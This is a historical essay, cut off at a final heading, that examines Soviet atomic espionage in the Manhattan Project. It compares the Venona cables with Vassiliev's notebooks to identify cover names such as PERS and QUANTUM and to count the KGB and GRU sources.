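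The cables also support the explanation that the station lacked suitable officers. Kheifets handed over to Grigory Kasparov in June 1944 and sailed for home in July. In September Moscow warned the station's chief that American surveillance of him had intensified and told him to suspend his meetings. By March 1945 an interim chief was in charge, and that month Stepan Apresyan arrived from New York, mainly to deal with the conference that founded the United Nations. In April Apresyan telephoned Isaac Folkoff, a veteran Communist and one of the station's oldest agents, who could hardly remember the password and had forgotten the arrangements for a meeting. In September Apresyan complained to Moscow that he could not visit his contacts without a car.

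The officers who drew up the February 1944 order to pursue Oppenheimer named three people through whom the KGB could approach him: MAP, JACK and LOBUS. The name MAP also appears in the San Francisco cables, for an unidentified woman whom Kheifets proposed in November 1943 to use as a go-between with the censor. On 3 April 1945 Apresyan told Moscow that he meant to resume contact with her and asked for her surname, because the interim chief was not sure of it. This is probably the same MAP, and if so, the station had lost touch with one of the three people named as routes to Oppenheimer.

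### Oppenheimer as a target

Oppenheimer appears in about ten of the entries that Vassiliev copied from the ENORMOZ file, dated from December 1942 to October 1945. Some actual sources appear in fewer, yet none of Oppenheimer's entries records a delivery, a courier or a meeting with a Soviet officer. For Klaus Fuchs, the same file gives the dates of meetings and, on one occasion, the number of pages he handed over.

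The longest entry, in the report of February 1944, describes Oppenheimer as a secret member of the Communist Party who was friendly to the Soviet Union. It adds that the Party had told its local organisation to break off relations with him so as not to expose him. The KGB did not know whether the GRU had recruited him. If it had, the KGB wanted him formally transferred, and if not, it wanted the GRU's papers on him. Whatever his politics, he was not giving information to KGB officers who still had to find out whether he was an agent.

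They had learned little more by the end of the year. In December 1944 David Greenglass named him as one of the scientists at Los Alamos, and New York asked Moscow about him. The Center replied that it knew only that he worked there and was "a major authority" who oversaw the work. It may have told the station less than it knew, as a precaution. But the February report had gone to the minister, and the officers had no obvious reason to hide a success from him.

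In April 1945 the KGB changed Oppenheimer's cover name from CHESTER to YEW, only because a Party contact was already using CHESTER. That October its Washington station reported that he had said, at a breakfast with Senator Harley Kilgore, that the United States could share the secret of the bomb only if countries cooperated politically. The report relied on the account of another guest, MOLE, and on what two other people had heard from scientists. The same month, Vasilevsky's department listed Oppenheimer and his brother as objectives for the station it wanted to set up in San Francisco.

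The GRU's files are closed, so it is harder to rule out that he helped that service. Moscow's statement in January 1943 that his recruitment did not seem possible is evidence against it, as is the KGB's plan in autumn 1945 to start pursuing him. Beria by then controlled the atomic intelligence of both services, so the KGB would hardly have proposed pursuing a man who already worked for the GRU, unless Beria had kept this from Vasilevsky's department.

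## PERS, QUANTUM and VEKSEL: cover names that analysts could not identify

Oppenheimer's name came up again when people tried to identify PERS and VEKSEL, two cover names in the atomic telegrams that NSA had left unidentified. He was not PERS and probably not VEKSEL. Famous scientists are easy to guess because investigators already know of them. But the Manhattan Project also employed tens of thousands of engineers, clerks and technicians, and two or three mentions in the telegrams rarely give enough detail to identify one of them.

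Vassiliev's notes supply real names for more than sixty cover names that the Venona analysts could not identify, according to the Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014). Where both the notes and the analysts name someone, they agree in nearly two hundred cases, and the notes correct the analysts in four. The analysts' error rate was therefore about 2 per cent, though only for people they thought they could identify. More than half of the cover names in the index remain unidentified.

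### The engineer who stayed in New York

FOGEL became PERS on 2 September 1944, when the New York station sent Moscow a list of new cover names. The same telegram changed Julius Rosenberg's cover name from ANTENNA to LIBERAL. The stated reason for the changes was economy, so the word PERS, Russian for "Persian", is probably not a clue to the man's identity. The Wilson Center lists only four mentions of FOGEL in the New York telegrams of 1944, including the one in this list. Some investigators speculated that he was Oppenheimer or another physicist, Philip Morrison.

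Vassiliev's notes describe someone much less prominent. In February 1944 FOGEL handed over an assembly blueprint for one section of an atomic plant, and by July the station was retyping his material for Moscow along with that of Klaus Fuchs. On 7 September the station reported that FOGEL had delivered nothing in August. He had told his contact, Rosenberg, that work on an experimental plant was moving slowly, apparently because major design changes were coming. The station asked Rosenberg to pay him particular attention and explained how important the project was in "the final, decisive year of the war".

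On 2 February 1945 Rosenberg reported that PERSIAN, as the translated notes call him, had turned down a job as a civil engineer at "Camp-1", the KGB's name for the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. He did not know what the work would be. He had a comfortable flat in New York, and the camp had no housing for his wife and child. He had also put 20,000 dollars, about five years' salary, into a summer hotel near the city, which he owned with a Communist partner and managed himself. The new job paid 80 dollars a week, and he already earned 75 and could make extra money on the side.

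Moscow Center badly wanted him to go. It offered to make up any lost income, suggested that he give the hotel business to a relative, and told the station to appeal first to his "sense of civic duty". But in May the station reported that his wife was ill and that his company was no longer offering to send him. He could not raise the subject himself, because people usually agreed to go there only if they had no alternative. He had spent March and April on routine calculations for water supply and ventilation. On 8 May he delivered a plan showing where the equipment was in a building called K-302, with four pages of blueprints.

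The KGB wrote in February and again in November 1944 that it was using him without his knowledge. The November plan also counts him as a recruited agent, which is odd if he did not know. Perhaps he thought Rosenberg was passing the drawings to the American Communist Party. By the spring of 1945 he was no longer unwitting. From 11 March a KGB officer with the cover name ALEKSEY met him every two weeks, and on 19 March the station listed him among its "probationers", which the Wilson Center defines as people who knowingly carried out a task for the KGB.

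His real name became public in 2009. History News Network's *John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr Say Rosenberg May Have Enlisted Two Spies*, an excerpt from a New York Times report, gives it as Russell W. McNutt. McNutt, a graduate of Brooklyn Polytechnic Institute, had worked as an engineer for the borough of Manhattan and died in 2008 at 93. American counterintelligence had known of him as a Communist sympathiser but had never connected him with Rosenberg's group. Haynes called it "a total surprise" that Rosenberg had recruited two atomic spies, McNutt and David Greenglass.

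The identification is about as strong as the notebooks themselves. The Wilson Center warns that the notes do not name some people directly and that it has inferred who they were, but it gives no such warning for McNutt. The notes and the cables also both show that the name FOGEL went out of use in September 1944. The newspaper report says that McNutt "helped build" the plant at Oak Ridge, but according to Vassiliev's notes he worked on it from New York and refused to move to Oak Ridge.

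He was also less important than NSA supposed. The cables showed that he was connected with ENORMOZ, but the analysts could not tell how little access he had to it. Moscow considered his opportunities limited. It was willing to pay for him to move to Oak Ridge because he might have had better ones there.

### The making of Perseus

PERS looks like a shortened form of "Perseus", the name of a master spy supposedly at Los Alamos long before Fuchs. But the Perseus story appeared in print in 1991, four years before NSA released its atomic translations.

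*The Atomic Volunteers*, an essay arguing that a real spy lies behind the Perseus legend, traces the legend to 1989, when the KGB's press bureau assigned Colonel Vladimir Chikov to write about Morris and Lona Cohen, an American couple who had recruited and carried messages for the KGB. Chikov had access to their file of more than 6,000 pages. According to him, a young physicist from the University of Chicago offered Morris Cohen atomic secrets in the spring of 1942, and Oppenheimer invited the physicist to Los Alamos early in 1943. Chikov first called this man "Arthur Fielding" and then "Perseus", the name he said the Cohens had used with their KGB controllers. As *The Atomic Volunteers* concedes, Moscow never assigned "Perseus" as a cover name, and it appears in neither Venona nor Vassiliev's notebooks.

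Anatoli Yatskov, a retired officer whose cover name in New York had been ALEKSEY, backed the story. He told the Washington Post in 1992 that the FBI had uncovered "perhaps less than half" of his network and that Perseus was still alive. Yatskov must have known that PERS was an engineer in New York, since he had met him every two weeks.

In 1994, Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior KGB officer during the war, cast doubt on the story in his memoirs. He had never heard of a source called Perseus and suspected that Yatskov or his colleagues had invented the name to hide other people. He also claimed that Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had both been sources and had shared the cover name STAR. Chikov saw a chance to discredit him. In a book he was writing with the American Gary Kern, he replied that, according to the Cohens' file, STAR was Perseus's courier and MLAD was Moscow's first cover name for Perseus.

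That reply discredited his own story, because the Venona cables showed that MLAD was Theodore Hall and STAR was Hall's friend Saville Sax. In the spring of 1942, Hall was a sixteen-year-old student with no connection to the bomb. When the book came out in France in 1996, the publisher replaced "Perseus" with "MLAD" over the authors' objections. Kern later concluded that Perseus was a composite of several spies, including Hall and an unidentified "Fielding".

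*The Atomic Volunteers* defends the existence of Fielding mainly with statements by intelligence veterans. Yatskov said he had five sources inside Los Alamos. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote that many atomic spies "have remained undiscovered". Someone in Moscow told Kern that newspapers all over the world would carry Perseus's obituary. They spoke about half a century later, and most of them came from a service that wanted to take credit for the bomb and protect its agents, so they had reason to say these things whether or not Fielding existed.

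The ENORMOZ file is better evidence, and it suggests that Fielding was probably not a KGB source. The essay itself says that the Cohens' group came under the New York station in 1942. Yet Fielding is missing both from the KGB's report to its minister in February 1944 and from the plan of November 1944, which names PERSIAN as New York's only recruit. In December the Center was still asking Greenglass basic questions about Los Alamos that a physicist who had worked there since early 1943 could have answered. If the KGB kept Fielding out of this file for security, it must also have hidden him from its own minister, or at least left him out of a report written to tell the minister who its atomic sources were.

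Some parts of the legend are true. The Cohens worked for the KGB, and Lona Cohen, under the cover name LESLIE, travelled to New Mexico in the summer of 1945 to meet Hall. Yatskov was also right that the FBI had missed people. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) traces a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos to a family called Seborer. But none of this shows that a physicist volunteered in 1942.

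### QUANTUM and the University of Cincinnati

The Wilson Center lists QUANTUM at three places in the New York telegrams of 1943. In the middle of that year he gave atomic information to KGB officers posing as diplomats, and the analysts never identified him.

Vassiliev's notes start a little earlier, in April 1943, when the station invited QUANTUM to the Soviet consulate to learn the results of his theoretical work on uranium. Two KGB officers met him there. One, Vladimir Pravdin, introduced himself as Vasily Ognev and claimed to have just come from the Soviet Union with instructions to hear him out. QUANTUM refused to tell them anything. He wanted to report in the Soviet Union because he did not trust the officers to keep his findings, or his dealings with them, secret. They said he could not go unless he first confided in someone in America. He then agreed to give his papers only to GRANDFATHER,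 apparently a senior diplomat. Moscow took so long to answer that GRANDFATHER had already left for home, and the station had to use his deputy instead.

The Soviet leadership turned down the request for a journey. On 1 July the Center told New York to use QUANTUM where he was. It knew of no atomic work at the University of Cincinnati, so it wanted him to find a job somewhere that did such work, preferably by invitation rather than by applying. The station could hint that his pay would depend on the importance of what he supplied, since he was "short on money". In November the Center, which had suggested that incentive in July, decided that he did not seem reliable and was "swayed only by money".

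By February 1944 he was missing from the KGB's list of people involved in the atomic work. The cables alone give a more favourable picture, because they show him supplying information on ENORMOZ. He offered his own theory, and the notes contain no sign that he ever had a post in the Manhattan Project. He gave the KGB information, but it still had nobody inside the project.

The case for Boris Podolsky as QUANTUM rests on combining two passages. As the Wilson Center explains, the notes contain no statement that Podolsky was QUANTUM. They record that he approached the Soviet embassy and offered to go to the Soviet Union to work on "the problem of Uranium-235", which QUANTUM also wanted to do. Podolsky was a Russian-born physicist best known for a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics with Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen. He was a professor in Cincinnati, so the Center's remark about that city strengthens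 the match. If the identification is wrong, a second scientist with ties to Cincinnati must have made the same unusual offer at about the same time. That is very unlikely, but the evidence is still somewhat weaker than for McNutt, whom the KGB named.

### VEKSEL or VEKTOR

NSA found the role of VEKSEL "uncertain but troubling". The name appears in the telegram of 21 March 1945 about a visit to Chicago by HURON, the physicist whom the KGB hoped to use there. Analysts guessed early on that VEKSEL was Oppenheimer. If so, the KGB had three names for him within a short time, since it was then changing his cover name from CHESTER to YEW.

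The notes point to Fermi instead. A one-line entry reads "Fermi – 'Vector'". It sits in the file between papers of 23 January and 5 February 1945, which suggests that he had this name before HURON's trip. HURON also knew him personally. Fermi had moved to Los Alamos by the time of the telegram, but a KGB list drawn up for June 1945 still placed him at the University of Chicago.

The difference between the two names, which in Russian are *veksel'* (a bill of exchange) and *vektor*, could easily be a codebreaking error. They begin with the same three letters, and their fourth letters, S and T, are neighbours in the Russian alphabet. The KGB's codebook of 1944 and 1945 was in alphabetical order, so an analyst who knew roughly where a word belonged could have chosen a nearby word by mistake. The Wilson Center suspects a similar error with Victor Perlo, an agent in Washington who appears as RAIDER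 in the cables and "Raid" in the notes.

This makes Fermi the better candidate, though the argument depends on a misreading that nobody has proved. Whichever man it was, VEKSEL was probably someone the KGB wanted to reach rather than a source. For the Academy of Sciences celebrations in June 1945, its officers had instructions to get to know Fermi and find out his political views and his attitude to the Soviet Union. They would hardly have needed to do this if he was already helping them. Vassiliev's entries on Fermi and Oppenheimer mention no meeting, payment or delivery. Sudoplatov is the main witness for the claim that the two men were sources, but he gave both of them a cover name that belonged to Sax.

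### Names still without an owner

A GRU telegram mentions a "progressive" professor who was a director of the Radiation Laboratory at the University of California. The analysts identified him, but NSA removed his name before releasing the translation. The Wilson Center suggests Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory and whose name would fit the gap. But Lawrence took no interest in politics, and the telegram places the laboratory in Sacramento, when it was in Berkeley.

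The index also places Fred Rose, a Communist who won a seat in the Canadian parliament in August 1943, on the same page of the GRU collection. The message on that page is therefore probably the August 1943 telegram about an agent in the Canadian parliament, and also the only GRU message among the forty-nine atomic translations of July 1995. Its mention of the professor would explain why NSA included it in that set.

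The table lists the other open cases with a known or possible link to the bomb. It includes two people without cover names and several names from outside Venona.

| Person or cover name | Where and how often | What the sources record |
|---|---|---|
| Professor at the Radiation Laboratory | One GRU telegram | NSA withheld his name |
| ERNEST | One atomic telegram from San Francisco, November 1945 | Offered information on how much uranium the plants processed |
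| PROFESSOR | One place in the San Francisco telegrams, 1945 | A source or agent in California; the link to the bomb is only a possibility |
| Visitor to the New York consulate | One letter in Vassiliev's notes, August 1944 | Left a secret document that Moscow found "extremely interesting" |
| ANTA and ADEN | Chikov and Kern's book; other sources also mention them | A married couple, both scientists, whom "Fielding" is said to have proposed as his replacements in 1947 |
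| MAR | Notes by the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin, published in 1999 | An early atomic source who walked into the New York consulate |
| SILVER | The same notes | A member of the Cohens' group, not described as a scientist |

*The Atomic Volunteers* lists two further names. GODSEND, an atomic source in Vassiliev's notebooks, came off the list when Klehr and Haynes traced the fourth Los Alamos spy. "Monti" is a name that the former KGB officer Alexander Feklisov invented in his memoirs for a scientist at Kellex, the company that designed the main uranium plant at Oak Ridge. He may be McNutt, who also supplied drawings of an atomic plant from New York. Feklisov called the information priceless, which does not fit Moscow's low opinion of PERSIAN, but he may have exaggerated because he was writing about his own successes.

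The evidence for the last three rows of the table is weaker than for the rest. ANTA and ADEN come from the same book as Perseus, though Mitrokhin's notes also mention ADEN. By Chikov's account, the couple became involved only in 1947, so even if they were real, they could not have been wartime sources on the Manhattan Project. The evidence for the visitor of August 1944 is stronger, because it is a letter that the Center wrote at the time. He and MAR both came to the consulate uninvited, but that isn't enough to show that they were the same person.

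## Sources the readable cables missed or barely showed

Analysts had cover names to work from for PERS, QUANTUM and VEKSEL. Others who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet services appear only once in the decrypted cables, or have no mention that anyone has recognised. Historians know of them from KGB notes, FBI files and, in one case, a Russian award ceremony. Five cases can test what the cables covered: Engelbert Broda and Melita Norwood in Britain, George Koval and Oscar Seborer in the US Army, and a visitor to the Soviet consulate in New York who is still unidentified.

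### Broda and Norwood in Britain

Broda, an Austrian chemist working in Cambridge, was the source codenamed ERIC. In August 1943 the KGB regarded him as its main source on both the British and the American atomic projects. The codebreakers had almost no chance of finding him, because most of the few London KGB messages they could read date from September 1945. By then he had been helping the KGB for more than two and a half years.

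ERIC's real name comes from Vassiliev's notebooks, which became public in 2009. In a summary of a London telegram from December 1941, the words "Bertel Broda" follow the cover name, which is better evidence than a remark in the margin would be. The notes also give his job as assistant to the physicist Hans von Halban, a job few people can have held.

Broda knew whom he was helping, though he took some persuading. He saw no need to meet anyone, since he had already written down all he knew, and he hoped his contact would not be an Englishman because he thought English comrades indiscreet. The KGB officer GLAN met him in an underground station in January 1943 and talked to him for over an hour and a half. By the summer of 1944 they had a system that allowed three meetings a week. Broda marked a page of the directory in a London phone box, and an officer who found the mark at the agreed hour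 went on to the meeting place. Broda refused payment and was annoyed when the station once gave him more than his expenses.

In March 1944 the KGB's London station reported that Broda had supplied the American design of an experimental "atomic mechanism", evidently a reactor. Broda said that the papers contained everything needed to build one, and the station presumed that the reactor in Chicago followed the same design. The plan of November 1944, which credited London with most of the KGB's information on the American project, named only Broda and Klaus Fuchs as agents in England, and Fuchs had been in America for a year. Broda had therefore probably supplied most of London's recent material on the project, which makes him the most important of the five to the KGB. His value to the Soviet bomb is harder to judge, because he saw only what the Americans sent to Britain, and Soviet scientists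 had hardly used most of the KGB's papers by October 1945.

Norwood appears in one readable atomic cable, as TINA. On 16 September 1945 Moscow told London that her information was "of great interest" and a valuable contribution to work in the field. NSA's account of the telegram doesn't mention her job or what she had supplied, but Vassiliev's notes give both. TINA was an Englishwoman born in 1912, a secret Communist and the secretary to the deputy director of the British Non-Ferrous Metals Association. The KGB had recruited her in 1935.

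On 22 June 1945 the London station reported that it had removed documents from her office for a second time. It obtained twenty new reports and the correspondence of specialists working on the subject. The two removals yielded more than 35 reports, all the atomic material the office held. The station planned to return with specially made keys to the safe in the autumn, when more material would have accumulated.

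Moscow upset that plan on 8 September by ordering a pause in contacts. The praise in the readable cable came eight days later, so it was presumably for documents she had already supplied. The codebreakers could read a telegram about her only because Moscow happened to send it in September 1945.

Vassiliev's entries on TINA do not give her real name, but her job matches that of Norwood, whose spying became public in 1999 through the notes of the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin. NSA accepts that TINA was Norwood without explaining why. She gave the KGB a large share of what one office knew, but the notes describe her material as metallurgical, a much narrower subject than Broda's.

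### Koval at Oak Ridge and Dayton

George Koval worked for the GRU, so he was unlikely to appear in either the cables or Vassiliev's notebooks. Vassiliev saw no GRU files, and the readable GRU messages from New York date from 1943, while Koval was at Oak Ridge in the autumn of 1944.

Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* describes how the Russian government itself revealed Koval as the agent DELMAR in November 2007, when Vladimir Putin posthumously made him a Hero of the Russian Federation. Putin, a former KGB officer, may have learned of Koval only in 2006, when he saw his portrait at the opening of a GRU museum and asked who he was.

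The GRU had trained Koval in the Soviet Union, but the US Army sent him to the atomic plants. The historian Robert Norris, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, calls this "just a lucky hit for the GRU". At Oak Ridge Koval worked in health physics, the protection of staff from radiation. The Atomic Heritage Foundation cites FBI files as evidence that the post gave him top-secret clearance. According to a review of Ann Hagedorn's biography *Sleeper Agent* published by the CIA (2021), he drove across the huge site every day in an army jeep and spent his leave meeting his handlers in New York.

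In June 1945 the army moved Koval to Dayton, Ohio, where Monsanto ran a plant that produced polonium. The bomb's designers needed this rare element for the initiator, which helped start the chain reaction in the plutonium. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he could move freely around the secret facilities and reported on the polonium work to a contact called CLYDE until early 1946.

The KGB had nothing comparable at Oak Ridge. In February 1945 Moscow Center stated that it had no agents there. This was not quite right, because in August Pavel Fitin reported that an agent called BIR had taken a job at the plant in December 1944. But repeated attempts to contact BIR had failed. The KGB file makes Soviet coverage of Oak Ridge look much worse than it was, because the successful agent there worked for the GRU.

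How much Koval's reports helped is uncertain. Hagedorn credits him with details of the layout of the Oak Ridge and Dayton plants, but she relies on GRU documents and histories, and the GRU decides what to release. His 2007 award is weak evidence of what his superiors thought in the 1940s, and the Red Army discharged him as a private in 1949. His access is better established, and few other Soviet sources had comparable access.

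### Seborer and the firing circuits

Oscar Seborer started work at Los Alamos on 21 December 1944, the day Moscow sent New York its questions about the place for David Greenglass. He was a private in his early twenties who had studied electrical engineering and had come from Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes identified him in 2019 as the fourth Soviet spy at the laboratory. They found the story in a few dozen of the tens of thousands of pages the FBI had released in 2011, and in its partly released files on Oscar and his brother Stuart.

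The main witness was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. Needleman confided in Jack Childs, a trusted Communist who was secretly an FBI informant. He wanted Childs to find out, through Canadian Communists, what had become of the Seborer brothers in Moscow. In September 1955 he told Childs that "Oscar was in New Mexico", and added that he would not draw a diagram. An FBI microphone in Needleman's office confirmed Childs's account of the conversation. That November Needleman wrote down Oscar's name and a note that he had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". He then burned the paper, so the evidence for these most incriminating words is Childs's report to the FBI.

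The FBI had investigated the brothers' Communist connections before, but had never suspected them of spying. By 1955 they were out of reach, because they had sailed for Europe in July 1951 with Stuart's wife and her mother and defected to the Soviet bloc the next year. The FBI also held back because a full investigation might have made Needleman suspect Childs, one of its best sources inside the Communist Party.

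The second piece of evidence is a 1947 message from Moscow Center, which Vassiliev copied. It concerns a group that included three brothers, RELATIVE, GODFATHER and GODSEND, and apparently a woman, NATA. An Amtorg employee code-named INTERMEDIARY had organised them. GODSEND had supplied atomic information from Los Alamos. The Center thought he was now at a university and wanted to know whether he could return to the laboratory. Oscar applied for a civilian job there on 28 May 1947, but withdrew the application a month later and went to the University of Michigan that September. The message does not give the brothers' real names, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if another man who had worked at Los Alamos also had two brothers in the same group and a handler at Amtorg.

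The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, calls the evidence "cumulatively very convincing". Some supporting details are weaker. For example, the claim that Soviet authorities gave Seborer the Order of the Red Star in 1964 comes from a post on a Russian web forum.

The cables missed Seborer largely because the KGB formed his group in 1945, when duplicate pad pages had nearly run out, and the codebreakers never read the 1947 message. Klehr and Haynes think he may have worked for the GRU before 1945. If so, his reports would have gone to a service whose messages are mostly unread.

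Laboratory records show that Seborer belonged to the group that developed the electrical circuits for firing the detonators of the bomb tested in New Mexico. The bomb used conventional explosives to crush a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction could start. Its 32 detonators had to fire almost simultaneously, or the pressure would be uneven and the bomb would fail. Seborer was good at his job. In May 1945 the head of his group asked for him back from a temporary loan, and twelve days later the director of the bomb test wanted him again because he would be "extremely valuable".

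A January 2020 New York Times article, reposted on RallyPoint, claimed that Seborer's knowledge probably surpassed that of the other three spies and that he had played "a crucial role" in how quickly Moscow copied the bomb. Its best evidence is a Soviet diagram from June 1946, four months after Seborer left Los Alamos. The diagram shows pairs of wires running to the detonators, as in the American bomb, with some labels in English first and then in Russian. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein thinks this design came from espionage, but he said only that Seborer's contribution "could have been unique".

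Carr rejects the newspaper's claim. Seborer was a technician, and laboratory policy limited him to the information he needed for his own tasks. He would have known the firing circuit and something about measuring explosions and assembling weapons, but nothing about producing plutonium and little about the physics of the bomb. Carr considers his access about as valuable as that of Greenglass, a machinist. In its published version of this account, the Los Alamos National Laboratory still ranks Fuchs as by far the most damaging spy there.

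The wartime laboratory had good security rules, but Seborer may not have obeyed them. In 1956 the FBI asked whether the laboratory's safes had stood open during working hours. Ralph Carlisle Smith, an assistant director who had been there, confirmed that staff could leave them open if somebody with access to the papers was watching. But Smith did not remember Seborer or know which secrets Seborer had been able to see. Carr is more persuasive than the newspaper because the Soviet diagram could also have come from Fuchs, who had handed over the design of the test bomb in June 1945.

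No document found so far records what Seborer passed. Needleman spoke of a formula and, in 1963, of plans that had gone to someone at Amtorg. Yet the KGB wrote in 1947 that the group "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest that both accounts could be true if Seborer had given his material to the GRU before the KGB took over. Needleman knew Arthur Adams, a GRU officer in New York. The FBI secretly searched Adams's apartment in 1944 and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Seborer worked there for most of that year, though Koval could also have supplied the notes.

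This explanation fits Oak Ridge better than the firing circuits. Seborer did not reach Los Alamos until December 21, 1944, when the FBI was already watching Adams, and the KGB formed its group the next year. The GRU would have had little time to get anything from him about the bomb itself.

### The visitor of 1944

The codebreakers read the New York traffic from 1944 better than any other, but they found no trace of the person who brought a top secret document on the bomb project to the Soviet consulate that year. The station mentioned the visit in a few lines in the list of enclosures to a letter and probably did not report it by telegraph, so better codebreaking would not have helped.

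Moscow's rebuke of 28 August, with its order to identify the visitor, therefore survives only in Vassiliev's notes. In it, the Center complained that the station was indifferent and that its officers were finding no sources of their own and leaving success to chance. The station behaved quite differently in October, perhaps partly because of the reprimand. When Theodore Hall's friend Saville Sax came to the consulate with a report on Los Alamos, the KGB officer who received him arranged to meet him in the city the next day.

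Nobody has identified the visitor. Vassiliev copied no answer to Moscow's order, and the atomic file up to October 1945 contains no later entry that gives a name. The known spies are poor candidates because the station treated Hall as a stranger when he appeared two months later, Greenglass came to the station through his brother-in-law, and Koval had GRU handlers.

The document may have mattered less than Moscow's anger suggests. The notes do not describe its contents, but other sources corroborated them, so at least part of its value was as confirmation. A single delivery is also worth much less than a source who returns, and the station had let this source leave without identifying them.

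### Where the gaps fall

The table sets each person beside the messages most likely to have mentioned them.

| Person | Where reports would have gone | What analysts could read | What revealed the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broda | KGB telegrams from London, 1943–1945 | Almost nothing | Vassiliev's notebooks, 2009 |
| Norwood | KGB telegrams from London, 1935–1945 | Almost nothing; one message from Moscow about her | Mitrokhin's notes, 1999 |
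| Koval | GRU telegrams from New York, 1944–1946 | No known translations | Russian award, 2007 |
| Seborer | KGB telegrams from New York, from 1945; perhaps GRU telegrams earlier | 4.2 per cent of the KGB's for 1945 | FBI files and the notebooks, 2019 |
| Visitor to the consulate | A KGB letter from New York, 1944 | Nothing, because it did not go by telegraph | The notebooks, 2009, but without a name |

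If the gaps were random, they would mostly hide minor sources. At the rate for New York in 1944, a source mentioned in one telegram had about an even chance of escaping notice. For a source mentioned in ten, the chance that all ten stayed unread was about 1 in 800, assuming each had the same independent chance of being read. In London the number of mentions made almost no difference, so Broda could meet KGB officers three times a week and remain as well hidden as someone who had met them once.

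The omissions also distort the picture of what the Soviets were learning. The readable cables give the best coverage of the KGB's New York station in 1944, and therefore of Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, who were all at Los Alamos by the end of that year. Among the sources the cables missed or barely showed, Broda supplied a reactor design, Norwood reports on metallurgy, and Koval information about the plants that made materials for the bomb. Carr considers producing plutonium or enriched uranium arguably the hardest part of building such a weapon. Fuchs also knew a good deal about separating uranium, but a historian with only the cables would see far more of the spying on the bomb's design than on how to manufacture it.

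Broda and Koval were among the best-placed Soviet sources in the project, but they may not be typical of the sources the cables missed. The missed sources we know about left traces in a KGB file, talked to the wrong person or earned a medal, and a minor source was less likely to do any of these. Vassiliev's notebooks fill much of the gap in London, but they cannot correct for the GRU's absence. Another GRU agent at Oak Ridge could have escaped both the codebreakers and Vassiliev.

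## How many atomic sources there were, and how the count changed

In the messages that became readable, the KGB and GRU claimed several hundred people in the United States as agents or contacts, according to NSA. That figure excludes the services' own officers but covers every subject, so it does not show how many people were atomic spies. As far as historians can tell, only four of those people knowingly supplied secrets of the Manhattan Project: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Russell McNutt. Other atomic sources worked in Britain or do not appear in the American messages. The total depends partly on who counts as a source.

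### Whom to count

In the count that follows, a knowing source is someone who, by the end of 1945, had given secret information about the Allied atomic project to a person they understood to be acting for the Soviet Union. Hall is a clear case. He approached the journalist Sergei Kurnakov in October 1944. In his report, which Vassiliev copied, Kurnakov wrote that he interrupted Hall to ask whether he understood what he was doing, and that Hall replied that only the Soviet Union "could be trusted with such a terrible thing".

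An unknowing source gives information without realising that it will reach a foreign service. In 1944 the KGB wrote of using Clarence Hiskey without his knowledge, through his friend CHAP. Hiskey's case is ambiguous. He swore CHAP to silence after telling him about the bomb, but when CHAP said he hoped the Soviets knew about it, Hiskey said he hoped so too. McNutt began as an unknowing source, by the KGB's account, and was a knowing one by the spring of 1945.

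Couriers such as Harry Gold and Saville Sax carried papers and messages but had no access to the bomb project. The KGB wrote in 1944 that CHAP, too, mostly did a courier's work. HURON, a physicist at the U.S. Rubber company in Detroit, had given the KGB valuable company papers since 1943, but his job in atomic espionage was to approach other scientists.

One of HURON's targets was METHOD, whom Vassiliev's notes identify as Weinberg, a physicist who stood in for J. Robert Oppenheimer at the University of California. HURON sounded him out in New York in October 1945. METHOD agreed that the Soviet Union should have its own bomb, but argued that security made it impossible to get material across the border and that Moscow would forbid any attempt. He was a Communist and had discussed the matter with a KGB agent, but nothing in the notes shows that he was a source.

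The same goes for Roy Glauber, who shared a room with Hall at Los Alamos. By Hall's account, Glauber said he would tell the Soviets about the project if he had the chance, took it back when Hall asked what he planned to do, and moved out two weeks later. Moscow Center treated the episode as a breach of Hall's cover.

The count leaves out BIR and QUANTUM, for different reasons. The KGB had recruited BIR in 1935, and he had access at Oak Ridge, but its officers never managed to contact him there and, as far as the file shows, he delivered nothing. QUANTUM delivered a theory of his own and had no known post in the project.

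### The KGB's own lists

Vassiliev copied three passages in which KGB officers listed the people working for them on the bomb. The February 1944 list comes from a report to the minister, Vsevolod Merkulov, and the March 1945 list comes from a letter in which the New York station described its problems. The third list is in Pavel Fitin's August 1945 report to Merkulov.

| Person | February 1944 | March 1945 (New York only) | August 1945 |
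|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | REST | CHARLES | CHARLES |
| Russell McNutt | FOGEL | PERSIAN | |
| CHAP | CHAP | | |
| Engelbert Broda | ERIC | | QUID |
| Theodore Hall | | MLAD | MLAD |
| David Greenglass | | CALIBER | CALIBER |
| BIR | | BIR | BIR |
| Melita Norwood | | | TINA |
| John Cairncross | | | LISZT, for 1941 |

The lists contain sixteen entries and twelve cover names, but these refer to only nine people, because Fuchs, McNutt and Broda each appear under two cover names. An analyst who did not know that cover names had changed would have counted twelve people.

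A gap in the table does not always mean that a source had stopped work. Broda is missing in March 1945 because New York was listing its own agents. McNutt delivered blueprints that May, so he may be missing in August because the KGB had a low opinion of him or because Vassiliev abbreviated the list. CHAP had in fact dropped out, since New York had lost touch with him by July 1945.

The officers also had a reason to make their lists long. The New York station counted BIR among the agents "working on this problem", and Fitin included him too, although the file records no delivery from him.

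Without BIR and CHAP, seven knowing sources remain. Oscar Seborer is an eighth if he was GODSEND. If he had given his material to the GRU first, as Klehr and Haynes suggest, that could explain why he is not on the August 1945 list.

The GRU's known sources were George Koval, Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the project's Montreal laboratory, and Fuchs, whom the KGB later took over. Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk, exposed Nunn May by defecting in Ottawa in September 1945, and a British court sent Nunn May to prison the next year. He may be the "May, Henry Norman" whom Fitin's memorandum of August 1943 places in London and lists as someone both services were pursuing. Koval and Nunn May bring the number of named sources to ten.

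### What the overlap can and cannot show

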